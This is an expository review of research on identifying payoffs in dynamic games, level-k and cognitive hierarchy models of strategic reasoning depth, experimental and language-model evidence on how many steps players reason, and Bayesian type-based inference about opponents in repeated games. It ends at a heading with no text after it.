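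In a dynamic game, current actions affect future conditions, so a firm may enter an unprofitable market because it expects to gain later. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study how to separate the current payoff from the value of future opportunities. They consider outside changes in the transition law, which gives the probability of each future state given the current state and actions, and outside changes in the rival's policy. A player can adapt its own policy to either kind of change, so both resemble mechanism interventions that the analyst did not have to carry out.

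Suppose a firm decides each year whether to advertise. Whatever the current state of demand, advertising raises the chance of a boom next year from 20% to 70%, and the firm values a dollar of profit next year at 90 cents today. Compare two accounts of its payoffs. In the second, advertising costs 4.5 more, but being in a boom is worth 10 more. The higher value of a boom raises the expected gain from advertising by 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, which offsets the extra cost, so both accounts predict the same choices. If the transition law changes so that advertising raises the chance of a boom by only 20 percentage points, the extra gain falls to 1.8 while the extra cost stays at 4.5, so the second account predicts less advertising than the first.

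A change in the rival's policy can also reveal whether the rival's actions affect a firm's payoff. If the rival enters half the time, a firm that earns 10 without the rival and 0 with it has an average payoff of 5, the same as a firm that earns 5 either way. If the rival starts entering 60% of the time, the averages become 4 and 5. Observing more transition laws without a change in the rival's policy can't distinguish the two firms, because the analyst still sees only an average over the rival's actions.

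Liu and Lin work out how much variation is needed when the firm and its rival each have two actions and there are two states, such as high and low demand. The firm has eight payoffs, one for each combination of state and actions. Adding the same amount to all eight never changes behaviour, so an analyst can learn at most seven differences. Each pairing of a transition law with a rival policy gives two equations, one for the firm's choice in each state. Three rival policies under one transition law therefore give only six equations, which is too few. Adding more rival policies under the same law would leave the ambiguity in the advertising example, but a second transition law provides the missing information.

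Three rival policies are necessary because part of the firm's payoff may not depend on its own action. This part has four unknown amounts, one for each combination of state and rival action. They affect the firm's choices only by making one state more attractive to reach than the other, so behaviour under each rival policy can reveal only the difference between the two states' averages, which gives one equation. One of the four amounts is the constant that no behaviour can reveal, and finding the other three takes three policies.

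These counts assume that the firm's payoffs stay the same when conditions change, and that the analyst knows how much the firm values the future and how random its choices are. Simpler payoffs can require less variation. With five rivals with two actions each, and enough states, an unrestricted payoff requires 33 rival policies. If each rival has a separate effect that adds to the others, seven policies are enough, and one transition law can be enough if the analyst observes more policies.

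The rival policies can also be very close together. Entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 are enough to identify the payoffs with unlimited data, but they would be almost useless in practice. Liu and Lin make this distinction between identifying something and measuring it. In the earlier example, a rival that enters 50.1% of the time changes the averages to 4.99 and 5. This gap is a hundred times smaller than the gap at 60%, so detecting it would take roughly 10,000 times as many observations.

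They prove that this loss of precision is unavoidable, however many transition laws or nearby rival policies the analyst observes. If each rival has a separate effect, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data for the same precision when rival policies vary a tenth as much. If the payoff depends on whether two rivals are both present, the analyst needs about 10,000 times as much, because the rivals choose independently and the small changes in their policies multiply.

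Standard confidence intervals can hide the problem because they do not account for errors in the estimated rival policies and transition laws. In simulations with two rivals and 8,000 markets, standard 95% intervals for two payoff contrasts that depended on the rivals contained the true value only 75% and 78% of the time. Liu and Lin propose a confidence set that accounts for these errors and remains valid when the variation is weak. It contained the true payoffs in 95% of the same simulations.

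Liu and Lin then checked how much variation real airline data contain, using American Airlines as the firm and Southwest as its rival. The data cover 2,204 route-quarters (one route in one quarter of a year) on 241 routes from 2016 to 2019. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so there were few chances to see how American behaves without it. They compared Southwest's policy across periods and route lengths, dividing the data in five different ways. In three of the five, the differences were no larger than random noise would produce. Even the real differences may not all be useful, because fuel prices and the mix of routes also varied and could have changed American's payoffs.

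In the main analysis, the data identify some of the ways American's payoff could depend on Southwest, but the confidence interval for the best-measured one is 52.7 logit units wide, where logit units measure differences in log odds. American's observed behaviour spans only 8.9 logit units, about the difference between entering 1% and 99% of the time. Narrowing the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much information, since (52.7/8.9)² ≈ 35.

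If the analyst assumes that Southwest has no effect on American's payoffs, the interval for the best-measured remaining contrast is only 0.29 units wide. The data do not reject this assumption, but that is weak evidence for it because they have little power to detect an effect.

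## Estimating how deeply players reason about each other

In an equilibrium, every player correctly predicts how the others will act. People playing a game for the first time often predict badly. The standard demonstration is a contest where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone realises this, no guess above 45 makes sense either, and repeating the argument leads to the only equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0.

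*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the average guess in experiments is typically between 20 and 35. An analyst who assumed equilibrium would have to conclude that the players had strange payoffs or made enormous mistakes. A simpler explanation is that most people follow the argument for only a step or two, or expect the other players to stop that early.

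### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

A level-k model starts from a level-0 player, who follows a simple rule without thinking about the other players. Level 0 usually picks at random, so it guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In a large group, where one guess barely moves the average, level 1 guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3, and level 2 guesses two-thirds of that, or 22.2.

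Each player in this model believes that everyone else is exactly one level lower. Camerer and his co-authors' cognitive hierarchy model instead lets players believe that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average level. Players know the relative shares of the levels below their own, but ignore the possibility that anyone else thinks as far as they do.

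If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% are at level 1. A level-2 player considers only these two groups, so believes 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% are at level 1. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and the level-2 guess is 26.7.

| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) |
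| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The same guess can therefore imply different depths. A guess of 24 is closest to level 2 in the level-k model and to level 3 in the cognitive hierarchy. A guess of 10 is closest to level 4 in the level-k model, but the cognitive hierarchy can explain it only as a random choice by a level-0 player. With τ at 1.5, players above level 0 in the cognitive hierarchy never guess below about 22.3, because even the deepest thinkers expect most other players to reason shallowly.

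*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) connects the two models by adding a parameter p, which reduces the weight players give to levels far below their own. Setting p to 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy model, and letting it approach 0 gives the level-k model. With p at 0.5 and τ still at 1.5, a level-2 player guesses 25. A level-2 player could therefore make any guess between 22.2 and 26.7, depending on their belief about the shares of levels 0 and 1.

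### From choices to levels

The quickest way to estimate τ is to choose the value that makes the predicted average guess match the observed average. Camerer and colleagues did this for 24 data sets from guessing contests. One came from Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, in which 66 German students played in groups of 14 to 16 and most often guessed 25.

| Players | Number of players | Average guess | Estimated τ |
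|---|---|---|---|
| Company CEOs | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| German students (Nagel) | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Across all 24 sets, the estimates range from 0 to 4.9, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. In 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55. Camerer and colleagues suggest that 1.5 would give reliable predictions in many new games.

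τ was fitted to match the average guess, so that match is not evidence for the model. The spread of the guesses is a better test because it was not used in the fitting. Across the 24 sets, the predicted and observed standard deviations had a correlation of 0.72.

The model does less well when only two people play. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so anyone who thinks even one step ahead should choose 0. More people choose 0 in two-player contests than in three-player ones, but far fewer than the model predicts.

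Estimating the level of an individual usually requires several games, and an assumption about mistakes. If a player has the same level in every game, the probability of that player's whole record is

Σₖ f(k) × P(a₁ | k) × P(a₂ | k) × … × P(a_G | k),

where a₁ to a_G are the player's actions in G games and P(a | k) is the probability that a level-k player chooses action a. Multiplying these probabilities over all players gives the likelihood of the data. The analyst then finds the shares f(k) and the amount of noise that maximise it. The noise usually follows the same logistic rule as in quantal response equilibrium, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

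The undercutting game in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) shows how choices can reveal a player's depth of reasoning. Two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number, or by picking exactly one less when the other picks 4 or lower. A level 1 player picks 4, the best choice against an opponent who picks at random. Level 2 players pick 3, level 3 players pick 2, and players at higher levels pick 1.

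Suppose someone plays three such games and picks 3, 3 and 4. Assume for simplicity that players pick their own level's number with probability 0.7 and each of the other six with probability 0.05. These picks have probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0245 for a level-2 player and 0.00175 for a level-1 player. Even if level 1 is twice as common as level 2 in the population, this person is seven times as likely to be at level 2 as at level 1.

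A player's estimated level depends on the model of mistakes. Level-1 players believe that their opponent is choosing at random, so they expect a slightly wrong number to lower their payoff only a little. The logistic rule therefore predicts widely scattered choices for level 1, and it will usually classify random data as level 1 more often than as any other type. Georganas and colleagues point out that this could partly explain why so many studies find that level 1 is the most common.

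### Games that keep the levels apart

In 2006, Costa-Gomes and Crawford published a set of 16 two-person guessing games that reduced this dependence on noise. Each player has a permitted range and a target, and earns more the closer their guess is to the product of their target and the other player's guess. In one game, your range is 100 to 500 and your target is 0.7, while the other player's range is 300 to 900 and their target is 1.3.

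A level 1 player expects a guess of 600, the middle of the other player's range, and chooses 420. A level 2 player expects the other player to choose 1.3 × 300 = 390, and so chooses 273. By the same method, a level 3 player chooses 382. The equilibrium choice is 210. Someone who chooses exactly 273 is unlikely to have done so by accident.

Georganas and his co-authors report that 48.9% of the guesses in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data exactly matched level 1, 2 or 3 or the equilibrium. When they ran six games of this kind with 116 students at Ohio State University, only 14.2% of guesses did, though that is still far above the 0.7% they would expect from random choices. They think the difference comes from the instructions, because Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave participants a longer explanation and a test that required them to calculate best responses. If so, part of the apparent depth of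 reasoning in the original experiment may have come from the training.

In Arad and Rubinstein's simple 11–20 game (2012), two players each ask for an amount of money from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who ignores the other would naturally ask for 20. A level-1 player then asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. Chen, Fong and Lin note in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (2023) that no more than 20% of participants used more than three steps of reasoning.

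### Where the reasoning starts

All these estimates depend on what the analyst assumes about level 0. In the two-thirds contest, a guess of 26.7 is level 2 in the cognitive hierarchy model if τ is 1.5 and level 0 guesses 50. In the level-k model, the same guess is level 2 if level 0 guesses 60, but level 1 if level 0 guesses 40.

*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) determines players' levels of reasoning from the messages that teammates send each other. In one of its examples of level 2, a player expects others to start from 60 and respond with 40, and so proposes two-thirds of 40. If the player's explanation is accurate, the message reveals both the starting point and the number of steps, which the proposed number alone can leave unclear.

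Without any restriction on how level-0 players choose, the model would predict nothing. An analyst could say that every player is at level 0 and that they choose actions with exactly the frequencies in the data. The model would then fit the data perfectly, for the same reason that a game with all payoffs at zero fits any play.

### Changing a distant player's payoffs

*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) measured depth of reasoning without specifying how a level-0 player acts. The experiment uses a ring of four players, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, and player 1 comes after player 4. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever player 1 does.

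Each participant takes every position in two games that differ only in player 4's payoffs, which give player 4 a different best action in each game. A participant in position 3 has the same payoffs in both games, so they have a reason to switch actions only if they expect player 4 to respond to the change. A participant in position 1 has to follow the effect of the change through players 4, 3 and 2. The table gives the equilibrium actions in Chen and colleagues' slightly modified version of the games.

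| Position | Action in the first game | Action in the second game | What the player needs to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | b | c | Their own best action |
| 3 | c | b | What player 4 will do |
| 2 | c | a | How player 3 will respond to player 4 |
| 1 | b | c | How player 2 will respond to player 3's response |

The method relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that people who reason only a few steps will ignore changes to the payoffs of players farther away than that. Economists use a similar restriction to study how an airline responds to a change in its rival's costs. Kneeland found that 93% of participants made choices consistent with at least the first order of rationality, which concerns play in position 4. The shares were 71% for the second order, 44% for the third and 22% for the fourth.

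Comparing ring games that differ in only one set of payoffs provides information that repeated play of a single game could not. But people also switch actions for no strategic reason. In a 2016 experiment by Lim and Xiong, more than three-quarters of participants switched actions between two identical ring games. Counting only switches to the predicted actions makes this behaviour less misleading, but a shallow player who switches at random still violates the assumption.

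### Ability or belief

In Nagel's experiment, two-thirds of the average guess was about 25. A player who understood the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have done worse than one who expected the others to stop reasoning after a step or two and guessed 25. A low estimated level may therefore reflect a realistic view of the other players, so it is only a lower bound on how far a player can reason.

Alaoui and Penta tested this in 2016 by changing what participants knew about their opponents. Some played against humanities students and others against mathematics and science students, or against people with high or low scores on a comprehension test. Participants' strategies changed with this information. The payoffs stayed the same, so the differences came from beliefs about the opponents.

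Chen and his co-authors tried to find the limit of each person's reasoning by replacing the human opponents with computers. They told participants that the computers maximised their own payoffs, believed that everyone else did the same, and believed that everyone else knew this about the computers. For comparison, participants also played against choices that other people had made earlier. The final data covered 293 students, who each played ring games and two-person guessing games in both conditions.

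One method classifies choices by how many rounds of eliminating bad actions they survive, which avoids assuming a level 0. In a guessing game with a target of two-thirds, a choice from 46 to 67 survives one round, 31 to 45 survives two, 21 to 30 survives three, and 20 or less survives at least four. A choice that survives many rounds doesn't show that the player reasoned through many steps, since a player who happens to expect a guess of 30 will choose 20 after a single step.

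In the guessing games, the share of participants at the highest level rose from 16% against people's choices to 30% against computers, while the share at the first level fell from 48% to 38%. Beliefs about others therefore explain some of the shallow play, but not all of it, because around 70% of participants overall still fell below the third level when they played against computers.

### Whether a person has a level

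If depth of reasoning is a lasting trait, a person's level in one game should help predict their level in another. Georganas and colleagues tested this with four undercutting games and six guessing games. The table compares how often a person had the same level in two games with how often this would happen if levels were drawn at random.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected from random draws |
|---|---|---|
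| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A person's level was fairly stable across the undercutting games but did not help predict their level in the guessing games. Georganas and colleagues found that having a higher estimated level than another participant in one family of games did not predict having a higher level in the other. They suggest that people have several rules of thumb, and that only some games prompt them to think in levels.

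Chen and colleagues argue that players' reasoning ability is more stable than it appears, because their changing beliefs about opponents obscure it. When participants played against computers, 38.2% had the same level in ring games and guessing games, compared with 32.8% expected by chance. When they played against people's choices, 41.3% did, compared with 40.3% expected by chance. The difference of 5 percentage points from chance against computers is modest (p = 0.058), and participants at the top level account for much of the consistency. Of the 74 who reached the highest level in the ring games, 52 also did so in the guessing games, but for participants at lower levels, performance in one game poorly predicts performance in the other.

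### Predicting choices in new games

A model of limited reasoning can predict a population's choices well even if individual players' levels of reasoning are unstable. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared several such models on data from earlier experiments in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013). Their *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) described quantal cognitive hierarchy as the best available predictor. In this model, players respond to a mixture of lower-level players and make mistakes that follow the logistic rule. The Poisson model without such mistakes was not competitive.

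Quantal cognitive hierarchy still needs a rule for level 0, and an error in that rule affects the predictions for every higher level. A player who seems to be at level 2 may be a level-1 player responding to level-0 behaviour that the analyst did not consider.

Zhu and colleagues, in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), used a much larger dataset to look for patterns that such models miss. In their data, 4,900 people each played 20 games from a set of more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player games, making over 90,000 decisions in total. Using a machine-learning model, they found systematic variation that the existing models did not explain. They then used that model to develop a simpler, interpretable one that predicts almost as well.

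They also find that people become worse at identifying a best response as games become more complex. This makes depth harder to compare across games, because someone who predicts the opponent correctly but miscalculates the response may choose what looks like a level-1 action in a difficult game. Fitting a separate level to each game would describe the result, but would not show whether players reasoned through fewer steps or faced a harder calculation.

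### Measuring language models

Researchers have recently given the same games to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues, leading models guessed about 18 in contests where people guessed about 37. With level 0 at 50, a guess of 18 lies between levels 2 and 3. But a model could also guess low because it learned the solution to this famous game in training, or because it predicts that its opponents will be sophisticated.

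*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) examines expectations about opponents by telling models that they are playing against humans, other AI systems or AI systems like themselves. The paper treats a change of guess in the last case as a sign of self-awareness. But a model could also change its guess because it had learned to associate AI with rational play, so the comparison is better evidence about a model's assumptions than about its self-awareness.

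Reasoning further than people do is not always an advantage. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict and simulate human behaviour, the best models won only 17% of their guessing contests. A win rate depends on how many other players there are and what they choose, so it does not by itself measure how deeply a model reasons. But a model that guesses close to 0 against people who guess 37 will usually lose, however well it understands the equilibrium.

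Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models from the older Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo concludes that a model's size sets its level of reasoning, and that the model recalls a level suited to the kind of game instead of working one out. Part of the evidence comes from a ten-round game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions fell over time, while the models' stayed flat or rose at every size. The models therefore did not reproduce human play over several rounds, but a model trained to be cooperative might behave the same way without any fixed depth of reasoning.

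Simple games also limit the depth of reasoning a test can detect. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes. The models chose the action that game theory prescribes 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. But in games this small, eliminating bad actions takes at most two rounds when it leads to a solution at all, so the test can't distinguish a model that can reason two steps ahead from one that can reason ten.

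Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, set out a condition for avoiding this problem. A game can identify levels up to K only if every level from 0 to K chooses a different action. A simple bargaining game fails this test. Two players each claim some of ten items, and both get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If level 0 claims six, level 1 claims the remaining four, and level 2 claims six again, so an observer who sees a claim of six can't tell whether the player thought two steps ahead or not at all.

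They therefore designed four games that separate at least levels 0 to 9. One is the 11–20 game with different numbers and bonuses, so that the published solution no longer works. Another places five players in a ring, with bonuses for choosing 3 less than one neighbour or 7 more than the other. Successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model can't get the sequence right by subtracting the same number at every step. The other two are an auction in which losers also pay their bids, and a game in which two players demand shares of a fixed total.

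In August 2026, they reported results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the model read a description of how deeply its opponent reasoned, and the correct response was one level higher, from level 1 to level 10. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past actions, which included some random variation. The table shows how often the models chose the correct action.

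| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a description | Other three models, given a description | All four models, given past actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring game | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually came within one level of the correct answer. In its written reasoning, it calculated each best response correctly but stopped one step early when the target was above level 4. The other models generally took the required number of steps, although Gemma 4 31B did worse at levels 9 and 10.

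These scores show that the models can follow a chain of reasoning much longer than the one or two steps most people use, but not how many steps a model would take if nobody described its opponent. The results with past actions come closer to that situation, and there accuracy depended heavily on the game. Zhang and Sarkar found that models sometimes erred even after identifying their opponent correctly. When the correct response was level 10, the models' stated expectations about the opponent were almost exactly right, but the models fell back on the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials. An analyst who saw only those actions would have concluded that the models had not reasoned about the opponent.

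## Working out an opponent's type during play

Someone estimating players' depth of reasoning usually has the whole record of play, but a player must act during the game on a partial record. The player's own actions can also change what the opponent reveals. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys ways for a program to predict the actions, goals or beliefs of others. One approach, type-based inference, starts from a list of candidate policies, called types.

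### Updating a belief after each action

The player gives each type θ a prior probability P(θ), and after every action shifts probability towards the types that predicted it best. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, write the belief after a history H of t rounds as

Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) L(H | θ′),

L(H | θ) = π(b₁ | H₁, θ) × π(b₂ | H₂, θ) × … × π(b_t | H_t, θ).

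Here b₁ to b_t are the opponent's actions, and π(b₁ | H₁, θ) is the probability that an opponent of type θ would choose b₁ given everything that happened before that round. A type can respond to the whole history, so it can be a policy that learns.

Suppose two players are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each cooperates or defects in every round. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent either plays tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's previous action, or always cooperates. Each type mistakenly does the opposite of what its rule prescribes 5% of the time.

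As long as the player cooperates, both types of opponent cooperate with probability 0.95, so even occasional mistakes don't help to tell them apart. A 50–50 belief about the opponent's type therefore stays at 50–50, whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand.

If the player deliberately defects once, tit-for-tat predicts a defection in the next round with probability 0.95, while always-cooperate predicts one with probability 0.05. A defection in reply moves the belief in tit-for-tat to

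(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%.

The player defects deliberately as a small experiment during play. If the opponent cooperated in reply, the probability would move to 5%. If the opponent defected in reply to this test and again to a second one, the probability would rise to 95% and then to 99.7%.

### Deciding whether to test

An experiment of this kind costs something, so the player has to weigh what an action earns now against what it makes possible later. In a repeated game against one opponent, the planning step of Albrecht and his co-authors becomes

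E(a | H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) Σ_b π(b | H, θ) [u(a, b) + γ max_a′ E(a′ | H, a, b)].

E(a | H) is the expected payoff from action a, u(a, b) is the payoff in this round if the opponent chooses b, and γ is the weight of the next round relative to this one. The last term uses the belief the player would hold after seeing b. The calculation therefore already includes the value of learning the opponent's type, so the player needs no separate rule about when to explore.

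Suppose the player compares two plans for the next 20 rounds. It can cooperate throughout, or it can defect once, cooperate in the next round while watching the reply, and then exploit an opponent that did not retaliate. If the opponent did retaliate, the player keeps cooperating unless the defections continue. The table shows total payoffs, ignoring mistakes, and adds a third type, grim trigger, which cooperates until the player first defects and always defects afterwards.

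| Opponent's type | Cooperate throughout | Defect once as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 59 |
| Always cooperate | 60 | 98 |
| Grim trigger | 60 | 22 |

If the opponent is equally likely to be either of the first two types, the test is worth 78.5 on average, and the player should run it. If the player also gives grim trigger a probability of more than about a third, cooperating throughout is better. The player can't check beforehand whether the test is safe, because grim trigger and tit-for-tat also look the same until someone defects.

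Exact planning soon takes a lot of computation. Each round of this game has four joint actions, so looking ten rounds ahead means considering about a million possible futures, and the number grows faster with more players or actions.

Albrecht and colleagues tested the method with a limited planning depth on 78 repeated games, each with two players and two actions. The player considered ten possible types for its opponent, always including the true one. It often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. The prior could still affect long-run payoffs, because it influenced the player's first few actions and the opponent adapted to those. The player consistently earned higher payoffs when its prior favoured the types it could earn most against than when its prior was uniform. The fast identification is less informative about real opponents, whose policy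 may not be among the types the player considers.

### What a correct type on the list guarantees

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves the classic guarantee for players who know their own payoffs and best respond to their beliefs in an infinitely repeated game. Each player's beliefs must contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the policy the other player is really using. The players then eventually predict future play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Albrecht and colleagues extend the prediction result to games that move between states, provided the opponent keeps a single type.

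A player can predict an opponent accurately without knowing its type. In one of their examples, two types both cooperate as long as the player does. After the player defects, one type starts defecting permanently with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the player defects once and the opponent immediately starts defecting permanently, the player's belief that it faces the second type rises from 50% to 83%. The belief stays there because both types now behave the same way. From then on the player predicts every move correctly but never learns the opponent's type.

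A player can also predict perfectly and still miss a better policy. Suppose it is 99% sure that its opponent plays tit-for-tat, but the opponent would in fact always cooperate. Using the figures in the table, a test yields 59.4 on average, slightly less than the 60 from cooperating. The player therefore never runs the test, so it keeps seeing cooperation and has no reason to reconsider.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) addresses this weakness with Thompson sampling, in which the player draws a type at random from its current belief and acts for a while as if that type were certain. A player that gives always-cooperate a 1% probability would then occasionally defect and discover its mistake. However, it would also sometimes run tests that seem not worth the risk, including against grim trigger.

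The grain of truth condition is easy to satisfy in special cases. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round and defect from then on, and will also defect for good after any defection. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, which is also a policy the other player considers possible. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

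For richer lists, the condition is much harder to meet. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that in many repeated games, players who best respond to sufficiently diverse beliefs will each choose a policy that the other was certain would not occur. Level-k reasoning illustrates the problem. If two players each consider only opponents at levels 0 to 2, both may respond at level 3, which is on neither list. If both add level 3, they may then respond at level 4. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalizes the result.

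Economists have found ways around this by weakening the assumptions. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every policy they consider possible, and shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. *Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity* drops the grain of truth assumption altogether. In its model, players occasionally revise beliefs that are predicting badly, and this is enough for play to converge to equilibrium.

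Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, instead construct a list that includes every computable policy as well as best responses to beliefs about the list. Two players who try to simulate each other never finish, so Wyeth and colleagues give both of them a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will do, choosing at random where a definite answer would make itself false. For example, a program might query the oracle about which of two actions it is more likely to take and then take the other one. The oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, so the program takes each action half the time and neither answer is wrong. An ordinary computer can approximate these policies ever more closely, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is. The result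 shows that such a list can exist, but it is far from a practical method.

### When every type on the list is wrong

A belief over types compares them only with one another. Suppose a player considers only tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, with 5% mistakes as before, but the opponent tosses a coin in every round. As long as the player cooperates, both types give each action the same probability, so the belief stays at 50–50. Yet under either type, the chance of ten or more defections in 20 rounds is only about 1 in 90 million. To notice that neither type fits, the player must also check how surprising the data are under each one.

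Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether an opponent is of a hypothesised type. The player repeatedly samples actions that the type would have chosen, scores how well those actions fit the type, and rejects the type if the opponent's real actions score very differently. They first tried the test on simulated opponents whose actions did not depend on the player's. Over interactions of 10,000 rounds, it was often close to 100% accurate, except when it relied only on the overall frequency of each action.

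The test rejected wrong types less reliably when opponents responded to the player. A wrong type may differ from the true one only in how it responds to something the player never does, in which case data from that player cannot rule it out, however much there is. Accuracy improved when the player acted at random, which explores more of the opponent's policy but gives up on earning a good payoff.

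Some wrong types are harmless. Suppose the player has to match the opponent's action just once, and the opponent alternates between left and right, starting with left. A player who considers only "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated" is wrong about both, but will succeed by the second round. A player whose only type is "right, left, repeated" will choose the wrong action every round while expecting to succeed each time.

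A list of types can cover more opponents if each type has a parameter, such as the rate of mistakes, that the player estimates during play. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) explains why the convergence guarantee then fails. If the player keeps changing its estimate, the types that its belief refers to keep changing too. If it instead spreads its belief smoothly over all possible rates, the exact true rate has probability zero. This may matter little in practice, since someone who estimates a coin's bias in this way also gives the exact bias probability zero, but still learns to predict the next toss well.

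### Opponents that change

The guarantees also assume that the opponent keeps the same type. Strong evidence for one type makes a player slow to notice a change to another. In the prisoner's dilemma example, each test multiplies or divides the odds by 19. After the opponent retaliates against five defections, the odds are about 2.5 million to 1 in favour of tit-for-tat. If the opponent then switches to always cooperating, the player needs five tests without retaliation just to return to even odds.

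Types that never make mistakes cause a worse problem. If an opponent switches between always choosing A and always choosing B, the standard formula gives both types a probability of zero once both actions have appeared. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. The sum correctly estimates how often the opponent uses each type, but it can be wrong for an opponent that never changes type. If the opponent always chooses A and the alternative type chooses A half the time, the sum gives the true type a probability of two-thirds, while the product would approach one.

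*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes several other methods, which try to detect when the opponent switches strategy. MDP-CL learns a second model of the opponent from later play and starts again if the two models differ too much. DriftER tracks how often its model mispredicts the opponent. BPR+ assumes that the opponent switches among a set of fixed policies, and reuses responses it learned earlier. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) points out that BPR+ detects switches from rewards, which works poorly in continuous environments. The paper's own method uses a running estimate of prediction error instead.

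Monitoring alone would miss some switches. If an opponent changes from tit-for-tat to always cooperating while the player cooperates, neither the opponent's actions nor the player's rewards change. The player would have to keep testing the opponent occasionally, even though each test could lower its rewards.

### Representations learned from data

A neural network can learn its own summary of an opponent, so nobody has to list the possible types. ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues presented in 2018, compresses records of a player's past behaviour into a vector, a list of numbers that another part of the network uses to predict what the player will do next.

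LIAM, the method in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses an encoder to turn the learning player's own observations and actions so far into a vector. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the other player's observations and actions from that vector, which trains the encoder to store information about the other player. The learning player uses the vector to choose its actions. In one task, the player could not see its own colour, but its partner could see it and send messages. After ten steps, LIAM identified the colour and the partner's action with more than 90% accuracy.

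*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) notes that LIAM assumes the other players draw their policies from a fixed set. The opponents in the training data therefore serve much the same purpose as the list of types, and a new kind of opponent can fall outside them in the same way. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), transformers trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners did not improve during an interaction. Showing them their partners' actions made little difference, so they probably had enough information but could not use it.

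### Language models as players

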